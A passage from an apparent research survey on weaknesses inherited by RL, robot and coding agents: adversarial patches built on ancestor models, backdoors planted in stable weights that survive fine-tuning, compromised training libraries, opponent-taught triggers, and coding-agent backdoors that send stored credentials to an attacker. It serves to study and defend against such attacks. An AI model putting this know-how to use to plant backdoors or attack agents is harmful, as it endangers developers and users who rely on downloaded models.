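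The transformer agent had the same weakness. With 65,536 visits, where it plays at about the level of the best humans, it lost 78% of games to an adversary adapted to it. With 512 visits, it even lost 2.5% of games to the original KataGo adversary. The weakness therefore does not depend on convolution, though a much deeper transformer or another design might avoid it.

The two agents still shared the rules of Go and the method of self-play. Tseng and colleagues suspect that self-play caused the weakness, because an agent that only meets an equal opponent with the same habits has little reason to explore unusual positions. If neither side builds large rings, the agent doesn't learn to judge them. The weakness would then come from a gap in the agents' experience, which depends on how they practise as well as on the game. Nobody has yet confirmed this by training an equally strong Go agent without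 self-play and attacking it in the same way.

The two explanations probably apply to different weaknesses. Pixel perturbations exploit how a network responds to tiny changes in its input, and networks with similar designs may well respond alike. The ring attack exploits a type of position the agents never learned to judge. Training from scratch would not remove either weakness if the new agent had the same design and practised in the same way.

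## Weaknesses inherited through shared weights

An agent that starts from a public model can have weaknesses specific to that model's weights, in addition to the weaknesses that separately trained agents share. An attacker who downloads the same model can look for these weaknesses without interacting with the agent.

### How much of an attack survives fine-tuning

Suppose an attacker downloads the public encoder used in a robot arm and designs a sticker on it. In the public copy, the sticker shifts the encoder's features by d. The developer has fine-tuned the arm's copy, so there the same sticker shifts them by d + e, where e is the difference that fine-tuning made. Let m be the *decision margin*, the lead that the right action has over its nearest rival when the view is clear, and let u measure how strongly each feature affects that lead. To a first approximation, the sticker changes the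 lead by u · (d + e), and the arm picks the wrong action if

u · (d + e) < −m

Take a case with only two features, where u is (0.6, 0.8), the margin is 1, and the sticker shifts the features in the public copy by (−1.5, −1.0). Depending on the fine-tuning, the sticker could have any of these effects on the arm:

| Fine-tuned arm | Feature shift | Change in lead | Remaining lead |
|---|---|---|---|
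| Encoder unchanged | (−1.5, −1.0) | −1.7 | −0.7, wrong action |
| Encoder slightly changed | (−1.1, −0.8) | −1.3 | −0.3, wrong action |
| Encoder heavily changed | (−0.6, −0.3) | −0.6 | 0.4, right action |
| Encoder slightly changed, margin of 2 | (−1.1, −0.8) | −1.3 | 0.7, right action |
| Shift in a different direction | (−1.6, 1.2) | 0 | 1.0, right action |

In the last row, the shift is larger than in the public copy, but its two parts cancel out and the arm behaves normally.

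The attacker can measure d but doesn't know e, u or m. A larger d helps the attacker because fine-tuning then has more to undo. But a large shift in a random direction is not enough, because its effects mostly cancel out, as they do with random changes to pixels. An attack designed on a public model therefore works only if the arm's action layers rely on the features that the attacker disturbed. This is plausible, since a developer copies an encoder because its features are useful.

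Many robot policies output a movement instead of choosing among a few options. For these, Liu, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *One Patch, Many Policies*, use the same kind of approximation:

ΔA ≈ J · Δh

Here Δh is the change in the features just before the action output, J is a matrix of sensitivities and ΔA is the change in the movement. The attempt fails if the movement is off by more than the task tolerates. An error of one centimetre may not matter when the arm grasps a wide cup, but it does when the arm has to fit a peg into a hole. Both formulas hold only for small changes, so they only roughly predict the effect of a large patch.

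### Attacks built from public image models

Direct evidence that copied weights can pass on a weakness comes from small image classifiers, for which training a comparison network from scratch takes little compute. In *Two Sides of the Same Coin*, Zhang, Song and colleagues (2020) trained a source network on 60,000 handwritten digits, then trained target networks on only 74 digits from another collection. One target started from random weights, and one was a fine-tuned copy of the source. In a further test, the source and the target were both fine-tuned copies of a third network trained on photographs of house numbers.

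They altered test digits with the fast gradient sign method, using only the source network and changing each pixel by up to a sixteenth of its range. On these digits, accuracy was over 80% for the target trained from scratch, 70.59% for the target that shared an ancestor with the source, and 17.53% for the direct copy. This is the comparison between arms A and B that the robot studies lack, and it shows that most of the copy's weakness was inherited. But 74 images may have changed the copy very little, so this is close to a worst case.

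Fine-tuning also made the networks harder to attack directly. In another pair of tasks, accuracy under a one-step attack with full access to the target network was 84.96% for a fine-tuned network and 50.86% for one trained from scratch. A stronger attack might have narrowed the gap. Both effects were larger when the source task resembled the target task more closely, so the similarity that makes a source useful for training can also make it more useful to an attacker.

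Developers often download only an encoder and train their own classifier on top. *Downstream-agnostic Adversarial Examples* (Zhou, Hu and colleagues, 2023) tested an attack by someone who has the public encoder but doesn't know its training data or what others will use it for. The attacker adds the same patch to every image, covering 3% of it, to push the encoder's features as far as possible from their usual values. For 14 encoders, each pretrained on the photograph collection ImageNet by a different method, the patch's average success rate across several classification tasks was between 91% and 95%.

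Their explanation of how fine-tuning affects an attack fits the formula above. Fine-tuning moves the boundaries between classes, so an altered image that has only just crossed a boundary can end up back on the correct side, while one far beyond it usually stays on the wrong side. The attack still worked well when they fine-tuned all the weights of one encoder on each of four datasets.

The study has no blank-patch control and no classifier trained without the public encoder. Its perturbations, which change every pixel slightly, also worked on classifiers whose encoders were pretrained differently, so some of the attack's success must come from weaknesses that many image networks share.

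### Patches made on a robot's ancestor

Pang and colleagues tested whether robot policies also inherit weaknesses this way. Their attacker had access only to Prismatic-7B, a vision-language model that has never controlled a robot. The developers of OpenVLA and of another policy, UniVLA, started from Prismatic and trained it further by imitation.

The attack's patch changes the visual features that enter the language model, including those for parts of the image the patch doesn't cover. It also weakens middle-layer features associated with parts of the instruction, such as the name of the object to pick up. Weakening these features amounts to guessing u in the formula, since a policy probably relies on them to choose its movements.

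They tested the patches in LIBERO, a simulator benchmark with four groups of ten tasks, and made 500 attempts per group. The patch appeared in a new random place for each attempt. The table gives average success rates, including the OpenVLA results mentioned at the start:

| Patch in view | OpenVLA | UniVLA |
|---|---|---|
| None | 68.75% | 93.08% |
| Plain grey | 48.15% | 74.35% |
| Random noise | 48.98% | 67.55% |
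| Made on PaliGemma, a more distant model | 48.73% | – |
| Made on LLaVA-1.5, a partly related model | 43.78% | – |
| Made on Prismatic, the ancestor | 33.20% | 45.95% |

The ancestor's patch lowered OpenVLA's success by 15.8 percentage points more than random noise did, and covering the view again accounts for over half of the total drop. Similarly, the noise patch lowered UniVLA's success by 25.5 points, and the ancestor's patch lowered it by another 21.6. Differences this large over 2,000 attempts are very unlikely to be due to chance.

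Ancestry may not account for all of these 15.8 points. The patch made on LLaVA-1.5, which shares only its language component with OpenVLA, did 5.2 points more damage than noise. Those 5.2 points could come from the shared component or from the general tendency of patches to carry over between separately trained networks. The other 10.6 points appeared only when the patch was made on the true ancestor.

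The PaliGemma control is weaker than it looks. Its patch harmed OpenVLA no more than noise did, as expected from a distantly related model, but patches made on PaliGemma also had almost no effect on π0.5, which descends from it. The patches may therefore be poor ones, whatever the target. A patch that works on its own model's descendants but fails on OpenVLA would be a better control. Pang and colleagues also did not test the LLaVA and PaliGemma patches on UniVLA, so the evidence that ancestry matters is stronger for OpenVLA than for UniVLA.

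OpenVLA and UniVLA also learned from similar robot demonstrations, so a patch that transfers between them might exploit something in that shared data. Prismatic had not been trained on robot recordings, so the shared data cannot explain why a patch made on Prismatic works. The attacker didn't need images from the simulator either. Patches designed with photographs of real robots left success at 32.90% for OpenVLA and 46.85% for UniVLA, almost the same as patches designed with simulator images.

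Pang and colleagues argue that the attack does most harm when a task depends on locating an object precisely, and least in long tasks, which can fail for many other reasons. For OpenVLA, the ancestor's patch lowered success by 27.2 points more than noise on the spatial tasks but only 8.3 points more on the long ones. However, OpenVLA completed just 21.5% of the long tasks with noise in view, so the patch could not have lowered success there by more than 21.5 points. Relative to success with noise, the drops were similar, at 41% on the spatial tasks and 39% on the long ones. UniVLA's largest drop, 30.6 points, was on the long tasks, which contradicts their explanation.

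The patch had this effect while changing the robot's movements only slightly. On single images from the spatial tasks, the ancestor's patch changed OpenVLA's movements by about 12% more than noise did, judging by the similarity scores Pang and colleagues report. Yet success on those tasks fell from 66.2% with noise to 39.0% with the patch. Presumably the extra errors added up over an attempt, or made a grasp just too inaccurate for the task.

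### Why π0.5 was hard to attack

The attack had little effect on π0.5. The policy succeeded in 96.6% of attempts with a clear view, 94.6% with random noise, and 92.2% with the most effective patch made using its ancestor, PaliGemma. That patch lowered success by only 2.4 points compared with noise.

Pang and colleagues offer two explanations. The developers of π0.5 changed many of PaliGemma's weights, so π0.5's features may no longer respond to the patch as PaliGemma's do. In that case, e in the formula would be large enough to cancel most of d. Alternatively, the action module, which refines random numbers into movements as in π0.6, might smooth out a disturbance before it reaches the robot. The experiments did not test either explanation separately.

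Their own results are evidence against complete smoothing. A patch made on OpenVLA, which is not an ancestor of π0.5, lowered π0.5's success rate to 87.7%, and one they designed with photographs of real robots lowered it to 82.9%. Both patches did more harm than any made on PaliGemma.

A larger decision margin is another possible explanation. A patch of random noise lowered OpenVLA's performance by about 20 points but π0.5's by only 2, so π0.5 is much less affected by any obstruction. It also has a second camera on the robot's wrist, although Pang and colleagues placed a patch in that view too. If the margin is large, an inherited shift in the features could persist without causing many failures, so a low failure rate would be weak evidence that the weakness had disappeared.

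The smoothing explanation also predicts that π0, the predecessor of π0.5, should be hard to attack. It too descends from PaliGemma and generates movements in a similar way. *Defending Vision-Language-Action Models against Transferable Attacks via Visual-Proprioceptive Consistency* reports results for several attacks on π0 in the same simulator. π0's success rate averaged 92% across the four groups of tasks with a clear view. It fell to 21% with a patch designed by the method Fu, Jiang and colleagues (2026) describe in *VLA-Hijack*, so iterative refinement did not remove the disturbance from that patch.

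This result doesn't rule out the explanation based on changed weights, because the attacker designed the patch on π0 itself, so it didn't matter how far fine-tuning had moved the weights from PaliGemma's. The table of attack results also has no random-noise control. Two other patch designs left success at 76% and 82%, while in a separate test by Liu, Lin and colleagues, a random patch lowered π0's success from 93% to 76%. Their patch had a different size and position, but the comparison suggests that the two weaker attacks may have done little more than block the view.

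An unoptimised picture of a second robot arm lowered π0's success to 45%. Like the fake ball in Pong, it could confuse almost any policy that has to find its own arm in the image. Fu and colleagues' patches exploit the same confusion by suppressing the features of the real arm and giving the patch features that resemble an arm. Some of the damage to π0 may therefore come from the way such robots use their cameras rather than from a flaw inherited through particular weights.

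The clearest evidence against smoothing comes from an attack on π0.5. In *RefCloth*, Liu, Li and colleagues (2026) designed a tablecloth pattern using OpenVLA-OFT, a later version of OpenVLA, and tested the same pattern on π0.5. π0.5 succeeded in 92.75% of attempts with a plain cloth, about 86% with random patterns of similar contrast and smoothness, and 49% with the designed pattern.

The tablecloth covers much more of the image than Pang and colleagues' 5% patch. Across the four groups of tasks, it typically filled 12–24% of the main view and 23–40% of the wrist camera's view. For one group, Liu and colleagues also tested the designed pattern in only one camera's view at a time. The success rate was 98% with a plain cloth, 88% with the pattern in the main view only, 75% with it in the wrist view only, and 34% with it in both. π0.5 can apparently compensate for a disturbance in one view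 if the other is reliable.

Iterative refinement may weaken some disturbances, but these results show that it does not protect a policy by itself. Heavily changed weights remain a plausible reason why Pang and colleagues' attack failed, since every attack that clearly worked on π0 or π0.5 started from a robot policy rather than the ancestor. A useful next test would apply their method directly to π0.5, with a patch of the same size in the same positions. If that patch worked, the changes made during fine-tuning would be the likely reason the ancestor's patch failed. If it also failed, the margin or the action module would be a better explanation.

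### Patches made on one robot policy and used on another

Attackers can often download a related robot policy as well as the ancestor model. The next table gives average success rates in LIBERO for patterns designed on one policy and used on another. The first three rows are from Fu and colleagues, the next two from the tablecloth study and the last two from *One Patch, Many Policies*. The random patterns were the same size as the designed ones.

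| Policy used to design the pattern | Policy attacked | Random pattern | Designed pattern |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA, spatial tasks | OpenVLA, versions for other tasks | 66% | 0.1% |
| OpenVLA, spatial tasks | UniVLA | 93% | 26% |
| OpenVLA, spatial tasks | CronusVLA | 90% | 79% |
| OpenVLA-OFT | π0 | 56% | 13% |
| OpenVLA-OFT | π0.5 | 86% | 49% |
| FastWAM | OpenVLA-OFT | 88% | 49% |
| FastWAM | π0 | 76% | 24% |

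The results for OpenVLA and UniVLA are consistent with both having inherited a weakness from Prismatic. A patch made on one version of OpenVLA caused the other versions to fail almost every time and also caused UniVLA to fail often. CronusVLA failed much less often, but Fu and colleagues do not report which pretrained models their policies came from, so this difference is hard to interpret. Results also varied widely among UniVLA's four versions, which failed in 25%, 81%, 88% and 100% of attempts, although their developers had built them in the same way.

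Two further results from this study suggest that the attack on UniVLA depends on shared features. An ordinary picture of a robot arm raised the failure rate of OpenVLA's spatial version from 27% with random noise to 66%, but it raised UniVLA's average only from 7% to 10%. The designed patch raised UniVLA's average to 74%, so its resemblance to an arm cannot fully explain its effect. An older type of patch, designed to cause the largest errors in OpenVLA's movements, was almost as effective as the new one on other versions of OpenVLA but caused only 18% of UniVLA's attempts to fail. OpenVLA and UniVLA encode movements differently, so a patch aimed at OpenVLA's action output would be expected to work less well on UniVLA than one aimed at the visual features.

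Common ancestry doesn't seem to be necessary for an attack to transfer, however. FastWAM is a *world action model*, a policy that both chooses actions and predicts how the scene will change. A patch designed on it lowered π0's success rate by 52 percentage points more than a random patch did, OpenVLA-OFT's by 38, and FastWAM's own by only 27. Liu and colleagues placed each patch under an object that the robot had to handle. When they moved the patch to the middle of the table, π0's success rate rose from 24% to 50% and OpenVLA-OFT's from 49% to 75%.

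The policies in these tests had all learned from demonstrations of the same simulated tasks, which could give them similar weaknesses even if they shared no weights. Some may also have inherited some of their weights from the same pretrained model. OpenVLA and π0.5 have different language components, but both have an image encoder from the SigLIP family. None of these studies included a policy that had learned the same tasks from random weights, so they cannot separate the effects of shared weights, shared demonstrations and similar designs. They show that an attacker can do a lot of damage without knowing exactly which pretrained model the target was built from.

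There is less evidence from physical robots. In the study that tested attacks on π0, an arm controlled by OpenVLA put a toy duck into a bowl in 19 of 20 attempts without an adversarial patch, but in only 5 of 20 with one in view. The comparison did not include a random patch as a control.

### The same test after reinforcement learning

All the robot policies in these attacks learned by imitation. None of the studies tested a patch made on a pretrained model against a policy that was later trained from that model with reinforcement learning, so it is uncertain how far their results apply to deep reinforcement learning.

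Much of the feature shift should survive. Shenfeld and colleagues found that reinforcement learning tends to stay closer to its starting policy than supervised training does, and training OpenVLA with PPO and low-rank adaptation leaves its original weights frozen. If an agent uses a frozen public encoder, e is zero there, and the attacker can compute the shift in the encoder's features precisely.

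The effect on success is harder to predict. Reinforcement learning could increase the decision margin by making the agent more reliable. It also trains the agent on the consequences of its own mistakes, so the agent may learn to recover after a patch pushes it off course. But training without patches does not directly teach the agent to ignore them, and the agent could come to depend even more on features that an attacker can disturb.

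An experiment could start with two identical copies of OpenVLA, continue training one by imitation and the other with PPO until they succeed equally often, and then show both the same patch made on Prismatic. A random patch would again measure the effect of covering part of the view. This would show whether reinforcement learning preserves the weakness more or less than imitation does, but the experiment would still lack a policy trained without Prismatic for comparison.

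Smaller agents would make that comparison possible. Researchers already train simulated robots with PPO on frozen public encoders, and small networks trained from scratch can learn some of the same tasks. An attacker could design a patch on the public encoder and use it on both kinds of agent. If the patch did much more harm than noise to the agents with the public encoder, but not to those trained from scratch, this would be direct evidence of an inherited vulnerability in deep reinforcement learning.

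## Backdoors that survive further training

A patch designed on a public model works on a fine-tuned robot only if the weakness survives fine-tuning. An attacker who plants a backdoor acts before the developer downloads anything and can design it to survive fine-tuning. The backdoor can arrive in the downloaded weights, compromised training software can recreate it in every new agent, or an agent can learn it from a hostile policy during training. Only a backdoor in the downloaded weights is an inherited vulnerability, because compromised software and hostile policies can also affect agents trained from scratch.

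### Why clean training can leave a backdoor in place

Suppose a developer downloads a policy for a cup-lifting robot arm that drops any cup with a red dot, and fine-tunes it for a new kitchen where no cup has one. The planted behaviour never appears during fine-tuning, so it never lowers the reward, and the weight updates don't target it.

Fine-tuning can still weaken the backdoor indirectly, since the arm can forget it like any other skill that the new task never practises. Zhan, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding and Enhancing Backdoor Persistency in LLM Agent Post-Training*, analyse this with a first-order approximation. For one update on clean data, it has the form

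L_b(θ − η·g_c) ≈ L_b(θ) − η · (g_b · g_c)

Here θ is the weights and η is the learning rate. L_b is the loss on inputs that contain the trigger, and it is low while the backdoor works. The gradients g_b and g_c point in the directions in which L_b and the clean-task loss rise fastest. If they are at right angles, their dot product is zero and the update does not affect the backdoor. The update weakens the backdoor if the gradients point in opposite directions and strengthens it if they point the same way.

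A backdoor is also more likely to survive if it starts out stronger. Suppose that "open the gripper" leads by 5 when the red dot is in view, and that each clean update lowers this lead by 0.001 on average. After 3,000 updates the lead is still 2, so the arm still drops the cup. If the lead had started at 2, the same training would have removed the backdoor. In experiments with language models, Zhan and colleagues found that backdoors survived more often when they were stronger at the start and when the two gradients were more closely aligned.

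Some weights hardly change during fine-tuning, so a backdoor that depends on them is likely to survive. Freezing an encoder or using low-rank adaptation presumably preserves any backdoor in the weights that stay fixed.

### Robot models that arrive with a backdoor

Zhou, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Inject Once Survive Later*, tested an attack by someone who controls a vision-language-action model before its release but has no access to the user's data or later training. The user fine-tunes the model by imitation on clean demonstrations. The researchers found that such fine-tuning changed the weights in the parts that process images and language 100 to 1,000 times less than those in the layers that produce actions. They planted their backdoor only in the more stable parts.

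They also fine-tuned a clean copy of each model and showed it the same trigger, which is the control that most of the patch studies lacked. If c₀ and c₁ are the clean model's success rates without and with the trigger, and s₀ and s₁ are those of the backdoored model, they define attack success as

(1 − s₁/c₁) · s₀/c₀

with an upper limit of 1. It is high if the backdoored model fails when the trigger appears but otherwise performs as well as the clean one. The table gives average task success after fine-tuning, followed by attack success for the new method and for BadVLA, an earlier one:

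| Model and test | Clean source, trigger in view | Backdoored source, no trigger | Backdoored source, trigger in view | Attack success | Attack success, BadVLA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA, LIBERO simulator | 95% | 95% | 3% | 95.3% | 31.7% |
| π0.5, LIBERO simulator | 96% | 91% | 8% | 85.9% | 45.2% |
| SpatialVLA, SimplerEnv simulator | 43% | 41% | 1% | 91.7% | 39.4% |
| OpenVLA-OFT, physical arm | 29% | 28% | 5% | 79.8% | 36.6% |

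The trigger barely affected the clean models, so the planted behaviour caused the failures, not the extra object in view. This is the clearest evidence that a robot policy can inherit a vulnerability through its weights. The comparison with BadVLA is less informative because BadVLA assumes an attacker who can also influence the user's fine-tuning.

The 79.8% result on the physical arm is weaker than it looks, because even the clean model completed only 29% of its tasks there. The backdoor lowered success by 23 percentage points, compared with 92 for OpenVLA in simulation. Even without the trigger, the backdoored OpenVLA lost about one point from its usual 96.4% in LIBERO, and π0.5 lost about six.

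Attack success measures only whether the robot fails, so a robot that stops harmlessly counts the same as one that makes the movement the attacker planned. In one example from Zhou and colleagues, fine-tuning partly corrected the planted movement, but the arm's path still differed noticeably from normal. An attacker may therefore find it easier to make a fine-tuned robot fail than to make it do something specific.

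The location of the backdoor made a large difference. In OpenVLA, attack success after fine-tuning was 95.3% with the backdoor in the stable parts, 42.2% when the attacker trained all the weights, and 10.8% with the backdoor in the parts that fine-tuning changes most. These tests favored the attacker, because the researchers identified the stable parts by fine-tuning on some of the same groups of tasks that they later used for testing. A real attacker would have to guess the user's tasks, although a part that stays stable across many tasks will probably stay stable on a new one.

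All of these users fine-tuned by imitation, so the experiments do not show how long the same backdoors would last if the robots were trained further with reinforcement learning.

### Compromised training software

Replacing every weight does not help if the backdoor comes from the software that trains them. In *Beyond Training-time Poisoning*, Vyas, Caron and colleagues (2025) altered the part of a training library that stores an agent's recent experience. Their attacker needs a way to get the altered component into the developer's code, but does not need access to that code. The component can then change the states, actions and rewards that the agent learns from, giving the attacker almost as much influence as someone who controls the whole training run.

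Researchers trained agents for six Atari games by reinforcement learning, for 80 million steps each. In a separate attack, they edited the weights of agents already trained with PPO. This took minutes on a graphics processor and required no training data. An attacker could upload the altered copy to a public site under a name similar to the original's.

The table shows how often each agent took the attacker's chosen action when the trigger was in view, and how much of its score it lost:

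| Game | Compromised software: chosen action | Compromised software: score lost | Edited weights: chosen action | Edited weights: score lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pong | 97% | 100% | 99% | 100% |
| Breakout | 30% | 41% | 100% | 99% |
| Qbert | 31% | 71% | 100% | 100% |
| Space Invaders | 23% | 78% | 100% | 73% |
| Seaquest | 97% | 99% | 100% | 98% |
| Beam Rider | 100% | 92% | 100% | 76% |

With compromised software, the attacker had reliable control in only three games. In Breakout, the agent took the attacker's chosen action 30% of the time, barely more than the 25% expected from choosing among the game's four actions at random. The trigger still greatly reduced the agents' scores, even where it did not dictate their moves. Without the trigger, these agents kept between 76% and 100% of the normal score. A developer who knew what score to expect would probably notice a loss of a quarter.

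Vyas and colleagues argue that this backdoor survives any amount of retraining, even with a new network design, because the compromised software component plants it again each time. They did not test this with a separate retraining experiment, but the argument is convincing as long as the developer keeps using the component. A developer who replaces it can escape the backdoor by training from scratch, but fine-tuning the old weights may preserve it. Anyone who downloads those weights could then inherit the backdoor without running the compromised component.

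Editing finished weights has also worked on agents that learn from recorded data. *TrojanTO* (Dai, Ma and colleagues, 2025) planted backdoors in pretrained models for simulated walking, navigation and manipulation without access to the original training data. These models predict actions from sequences of past states, actions and rewards. Tampering with rewards, the usual way to attack reinforcement learning, had almost no effect on them, but linking the trigger directly to an action worked. These results show that an attacker can plant a backdoor after training, but they don't show how well it would survive a user's fine-tuning.

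### A backdoor taught by another player

Developers also download policies for their agents to practise with, such as opponents in a game. In *Fox in the Henhouse* (Liu, Cullen and colleagues, 2026), the attacker controlled only such an opponent. The opponent saw what any opponent sees, made only legal moves, and could not read or change the learner's weights, observations or rewards. When the learner responded to a certain sequence of moves as the attacker wanted, the opponent let it do better in the game, so the learner picked up the backdoor from genuine rewards.

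The learners trained with DQN or PPO on the Atari games Pong, Boxing and Surround, and the opponent started the trigger sequence with a probability of 3%. After training, the trigger worked in 31% to 67% of attempts against ordinary convolutional networks and in 39% to 91% against networks with memory. Liu and colleagues suggest that memory helps a learner connect its response with a later reward. In Boxing, the 91% rate was close to the 94% they measured for an older attack in which the attacker builds the victim's policy directly.

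In Pong, an agent trained without the hostile opponent scored about 19 on average, however often an opponent used the trigger. An agent trained with a 1% trigger probability scored 18.8 in normal play but only 11.9 when the opponent spent 30% of its time on the trigger. Training with a 3% probability lowered the agent's normal score to 15.3, so a more aggressive attacker risks making the agent visibly worse.

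They then tested whether further reinforcement learning removes a backdoor. A Surround agent continued training against normal opponents for 128,000 steps, and the trigger's success rate fell from 83.2% to 69.5%. The agent still lost two-thirds of its score when the opponent used the trigger often. This is direct evidence that a backdoor can persist through further reinforcement learning, but 128,000 steps is short for Atari training, and much longer training might remove more of it. Because the trigger was a sequence of legal moves, normal opponents may occasionally have made it too, giving the agent some chance to unlearn its response.

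The hostile opponent has to keep track of its own score and switch between several ways of playing, so it needs code in addition to an ordinary neural network. A developer who inspected the download might notice that code. Jump-start training and gradual handover also let an outside policy act while a new agent learns, but Liu and colleagues did not test their attack on either method.

### Coding agents

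The same risk exists for language-model agents, which increasingly start from models that someone else trained. For example, the company Cursor built its coding model Composer 2 by further training the open Chinese model Kimi K2.5, mostly with reinforcement learning. In *Trained to betray*, Minnich, Eliahu and colleagues (2026) at Microsoft warn that poisoned datasets and poisoned *checkpoints* (saved copies of a model's weights) can cause a coding agent to run an attacker's code.

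A coding agent is in some ways an easier target than a robot. An attacker has to bring the trigger into view of a robot's camera, but a coding agent reads files written by strangers, so the attacker can place the trigger in a public software project and wait. The agent can also run commands and often has access to passwords.

Zhan and colleagues measured how long such a backdoor lasts. They planted one in three Qwen coding models, so that the trigger made the agent send a file of stored credentials to the attacker. They then acted as an unsuspecting developer and trained each model on clean programming tasks, first with 3,000 supervised updates and then with 150 steps of reinforcement learning by GRPO. The attacker knew what kind of work the agent would do but had no access to the developer's data. Before this training, every attack succeeded. Zhan and colleagues also tested versions that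 the attacker had trained further before release to make the backdoor more durable:

| Model size | Ordinary backdoor after supervised training | After reinforcement learning | Strengthened backdoor after supervised training | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 billion parameters | 8% | 7% | 21% | 22% |
| 7 billion parameters | 20% | 20% | 74% | 76% |
| 30 billion parameters | 7% | 8% | 37% | 36% |

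Supervised training removed most of the ordinary backdoor, but reinforcement learning removed almost none of what remained. This fits Shenfeld and colleagues' finding that reinforcement learning preserves more of a model's old behaviour. The comparison between the two methods is not fair, however, because the reinforcement learning stage was much shorter and began with a backdoor that had already survived one round of training.

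In a harder test, where the trigger appeared as early as possible in the agent's work, attack success rose during reinforcement learning from 6% to 12% for one model and from 34% to 42% for another. Each figure comes from only 100 attempts, so both increases could be due to chance.

A low success rate can still be dangerous if the attacker gets many chances. At 7% per attempt, an attacker has a 52% chance of succeeding at least once in ten independent attempts. None of the models sent the credentials in 100 tests without the trigger, so a developer who ran only ordinary tests would have seen nothing suspicious.

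The 30-billion-parameter results are less realistic than the others. The original model solved 33.7% of a standard set of software problems, but the backdoored version solved only 6.7% before the developer's training and about 5% after it. Few developers would build on such a model. The two smaller models don't have this problem, since their originals solved none of those problems.

Other work on language models suggests that clean training does not reliably remove backdoors. Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) cites earlier Anthropic research in which several kinds of safety training failed to remove them. According to Zhan and colleagues, one was reinforcement learning with PPO that rewarded helpful, honest and harmless answers. Such training can make a model's ordinary answers safer without exposing it to the trigger.

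Microsoft's *Detecting sleeper agents hiding in AI model neurons* (2026) describes how an attacker could plant a backdoor in a capable agent model without any training, by editing fewer than ten of its units. As with the edited Atari agents, a downloaded model can be unsafe even if its developers trained it honestly, because someone may have altered the copy since.

### Demonstrations and real attacks

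Researchers planted all of these backdoors in models they controlled. *MS, 휴면 뉴런 10개 미만 조작해 AI를 잠복 에이전트로…클로드 코드가 대부분 찾았다* (송, 2026) reported that no real abuse had been observed when Microsoft published its work on editing a few units.

Attacks on the software around models, by contrast, have already happened. In November 2026, two malicious releases of Microsoft's agent-framework package appeared on PyPI, the main public store for Python software. *Microsoft Agent Framework Releases Poisoned With Credential Stealer* (Kovacs, 2026) reports that they stole login credentials for Microsoft's cloud and for software development services as soon as Python started. Separately, Microsoft shut down more than 70 of its own code repositories after hackers added malware to steal credentials from people who used AI coding tools, according to 404 Media's *Microsoft Hacked to Deliver Malware to Claude and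 Gemini Users*.

Attackers have also uploaded model files that run malicious code when someone opens them. *Model-as-a-Trojan* (2026) notes that safer file formats and scanners address this kind of attack but don't examine the behaviour stored in the weights. In all of these incidents, the attackers used AI software or model files to deliver ordinary malicious code, rather than training a model to misbehave.

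These incidents show that compromised training software is a realistic threat, since an attacker who can slip a password stealer into a popular package could also slip in code that plants backdoors. They are weaker evidence of a threat from poisoned weights. But the lack of known cases of poisoned weights is only mildly reassuring, because a learned backdoor contains no malicious code for a scanner to find, and the agent behaves normally until the trigger appears. An attacker might also be able to combine the two methods by stealing a developer's publishing credentials and using them to replace a trusted model with an altered copy under the developer's name.

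## Whether distillation passes weaknesses on

A distilled student learns only from its teacher's outputs, so it can inherit a weakness only if those outputs reflect it in some way. Strategic mistakes show up clearly in the outputs, but weaknesses to tiny changes in the input show up less clearly.

### What the outputs reveal

If the teacher of a cup-lifting arm always approaches from the left and knocks over whatever stands there, it gives "move left" a high probability in ordinary states, and a student that matches its outputs learns the same bad habit. *A Functional Perspective on Knowledge Distillation in Neural Networks* (2025) shows this with a small language model. The teacher learned from a text with every "the" changed to "tha", and its students learned the misspelling too. A student that also learns from rewards, as in kickstarting, can correct a mistake that lowers its reward during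 training. It probably wouldn't correct one that rarely matters in practice games, such as KataGo's misjudgement of large rings.

In the approximation used earlier, g(x + η) ≈ g(x) + w · η, the damage from a pixel attack depends on w, the network's sensitivity to each pixel. The teacher's output on an image gives the student g(x) but not w. Two networks can therefore agree on every training image and still respond differently to changes that never occur in those images. A student should be even less likely to inherit a backdoor, because the teacher shows the planted behaviour only when the trigger appears.

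In practice, the student does learn something about w, because many training images differ only slightly from one another. Ojha, Li and colleagues (2022) measured the effect in image classifiers, without reinforcement learning, in *What Knowledge Gets Distilled in Knowledge Distillation?* They altered 5,000 photographs to fool a teacher, kept the ones that succeeded, and tested them on students of a different design. These images fooled an independently trained student 44.2% of the time and students distilled from the teacher 48% to 52% of the time, depending on the distillation method.

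So only 4 to 8 points of the damage were inherited. Images designed to fool an unrelated network fooled both kinds of student about equally often, so distillation had not made the students more fragile in general. The inherited damage also disappeared when the teacher was a transformer and the student a convolutional network. In the digit experiment described earlier, copying the weights accounted for most of the vulnerability. This suggests that distillation passes on much less vulnerability than copying weights does, although the two experiments used different data and attacks.

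Useful properties can pass to the student in the same way. Ojha and colleagues trained a teacher to ignore changes of colour, then distilled it into a student that saw no recoloured images during training. That student gave the same answer for an image and a recoloured copy 82.1% of the time, compared with 71.3% for an independent student.

### Distilled Atari agents and random noise

Distillation can even make a reinforcement learning agent less sensitive to image perturbations than its teacher. Lyle (2022), in the thesis *Generalization Through the Lens of Learning Dynamics*, trained DQN teachers on Atari games for 50 million frames, then trained fresh networks on the teachers' recorded experience. Some students learned to reproduce all the teacher's Q-values, and others learned only to predict its actions. When Lyle perturbed the images, both kinds of student changed their behaviour less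 than the teacher did. The students that copied actions changed least, and in three of four games they scored about as well as the teacher.

Lyle's explanation starts with the early stage of Q-learning, when an untrained network's estimates of future reward are nearly meaningless. The network's targets then mostly reflect the immediate reward, which can jump from 0 to 1 between two almost identical images. Fitting these jumps pushes the network towards memorising individual images. Lyle found that as DQN training went on, an update for one state affected the estimates for fewer other states. A student avoids this early stage because it learns from the finished Q-function, which varies more smoothly.

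The disturbances, however, were random Gaussian noise, not designed to cause errors. In the earlier Pong example, noise had to be 168 times larger than an attack to have the same effect. Two agents that are equally sensitive to noise can therefore differ in their sensitivity to an attack by a factor of up to 168, depending on how w is spread over the pixels. A smoother function would help against attacks if every entry of w shrank, but the noise test cannot show whether this happened.

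The steadiness may also have a simpler explanation. When a DQN's best two actions have almost equal Q-values, slight noise can swap them, and a student that learns to pick one action may develop a larger gap between the two actions' scores.

Lyle also distilled PPO agents on games with randomly generated levels, and the distilled agents scored clearly better on unseen levels in five games. This is evidence that distillation can improve generalisation, which is a different property from resistance to attack.

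### Training a student to resist attacks

Qu, Ong and colleagues (2020), in *Adversary Agnostic Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning*, did test deliberate attacks. They designed a distillation loss that makes the student harder to attack without showing it any attacks during training:

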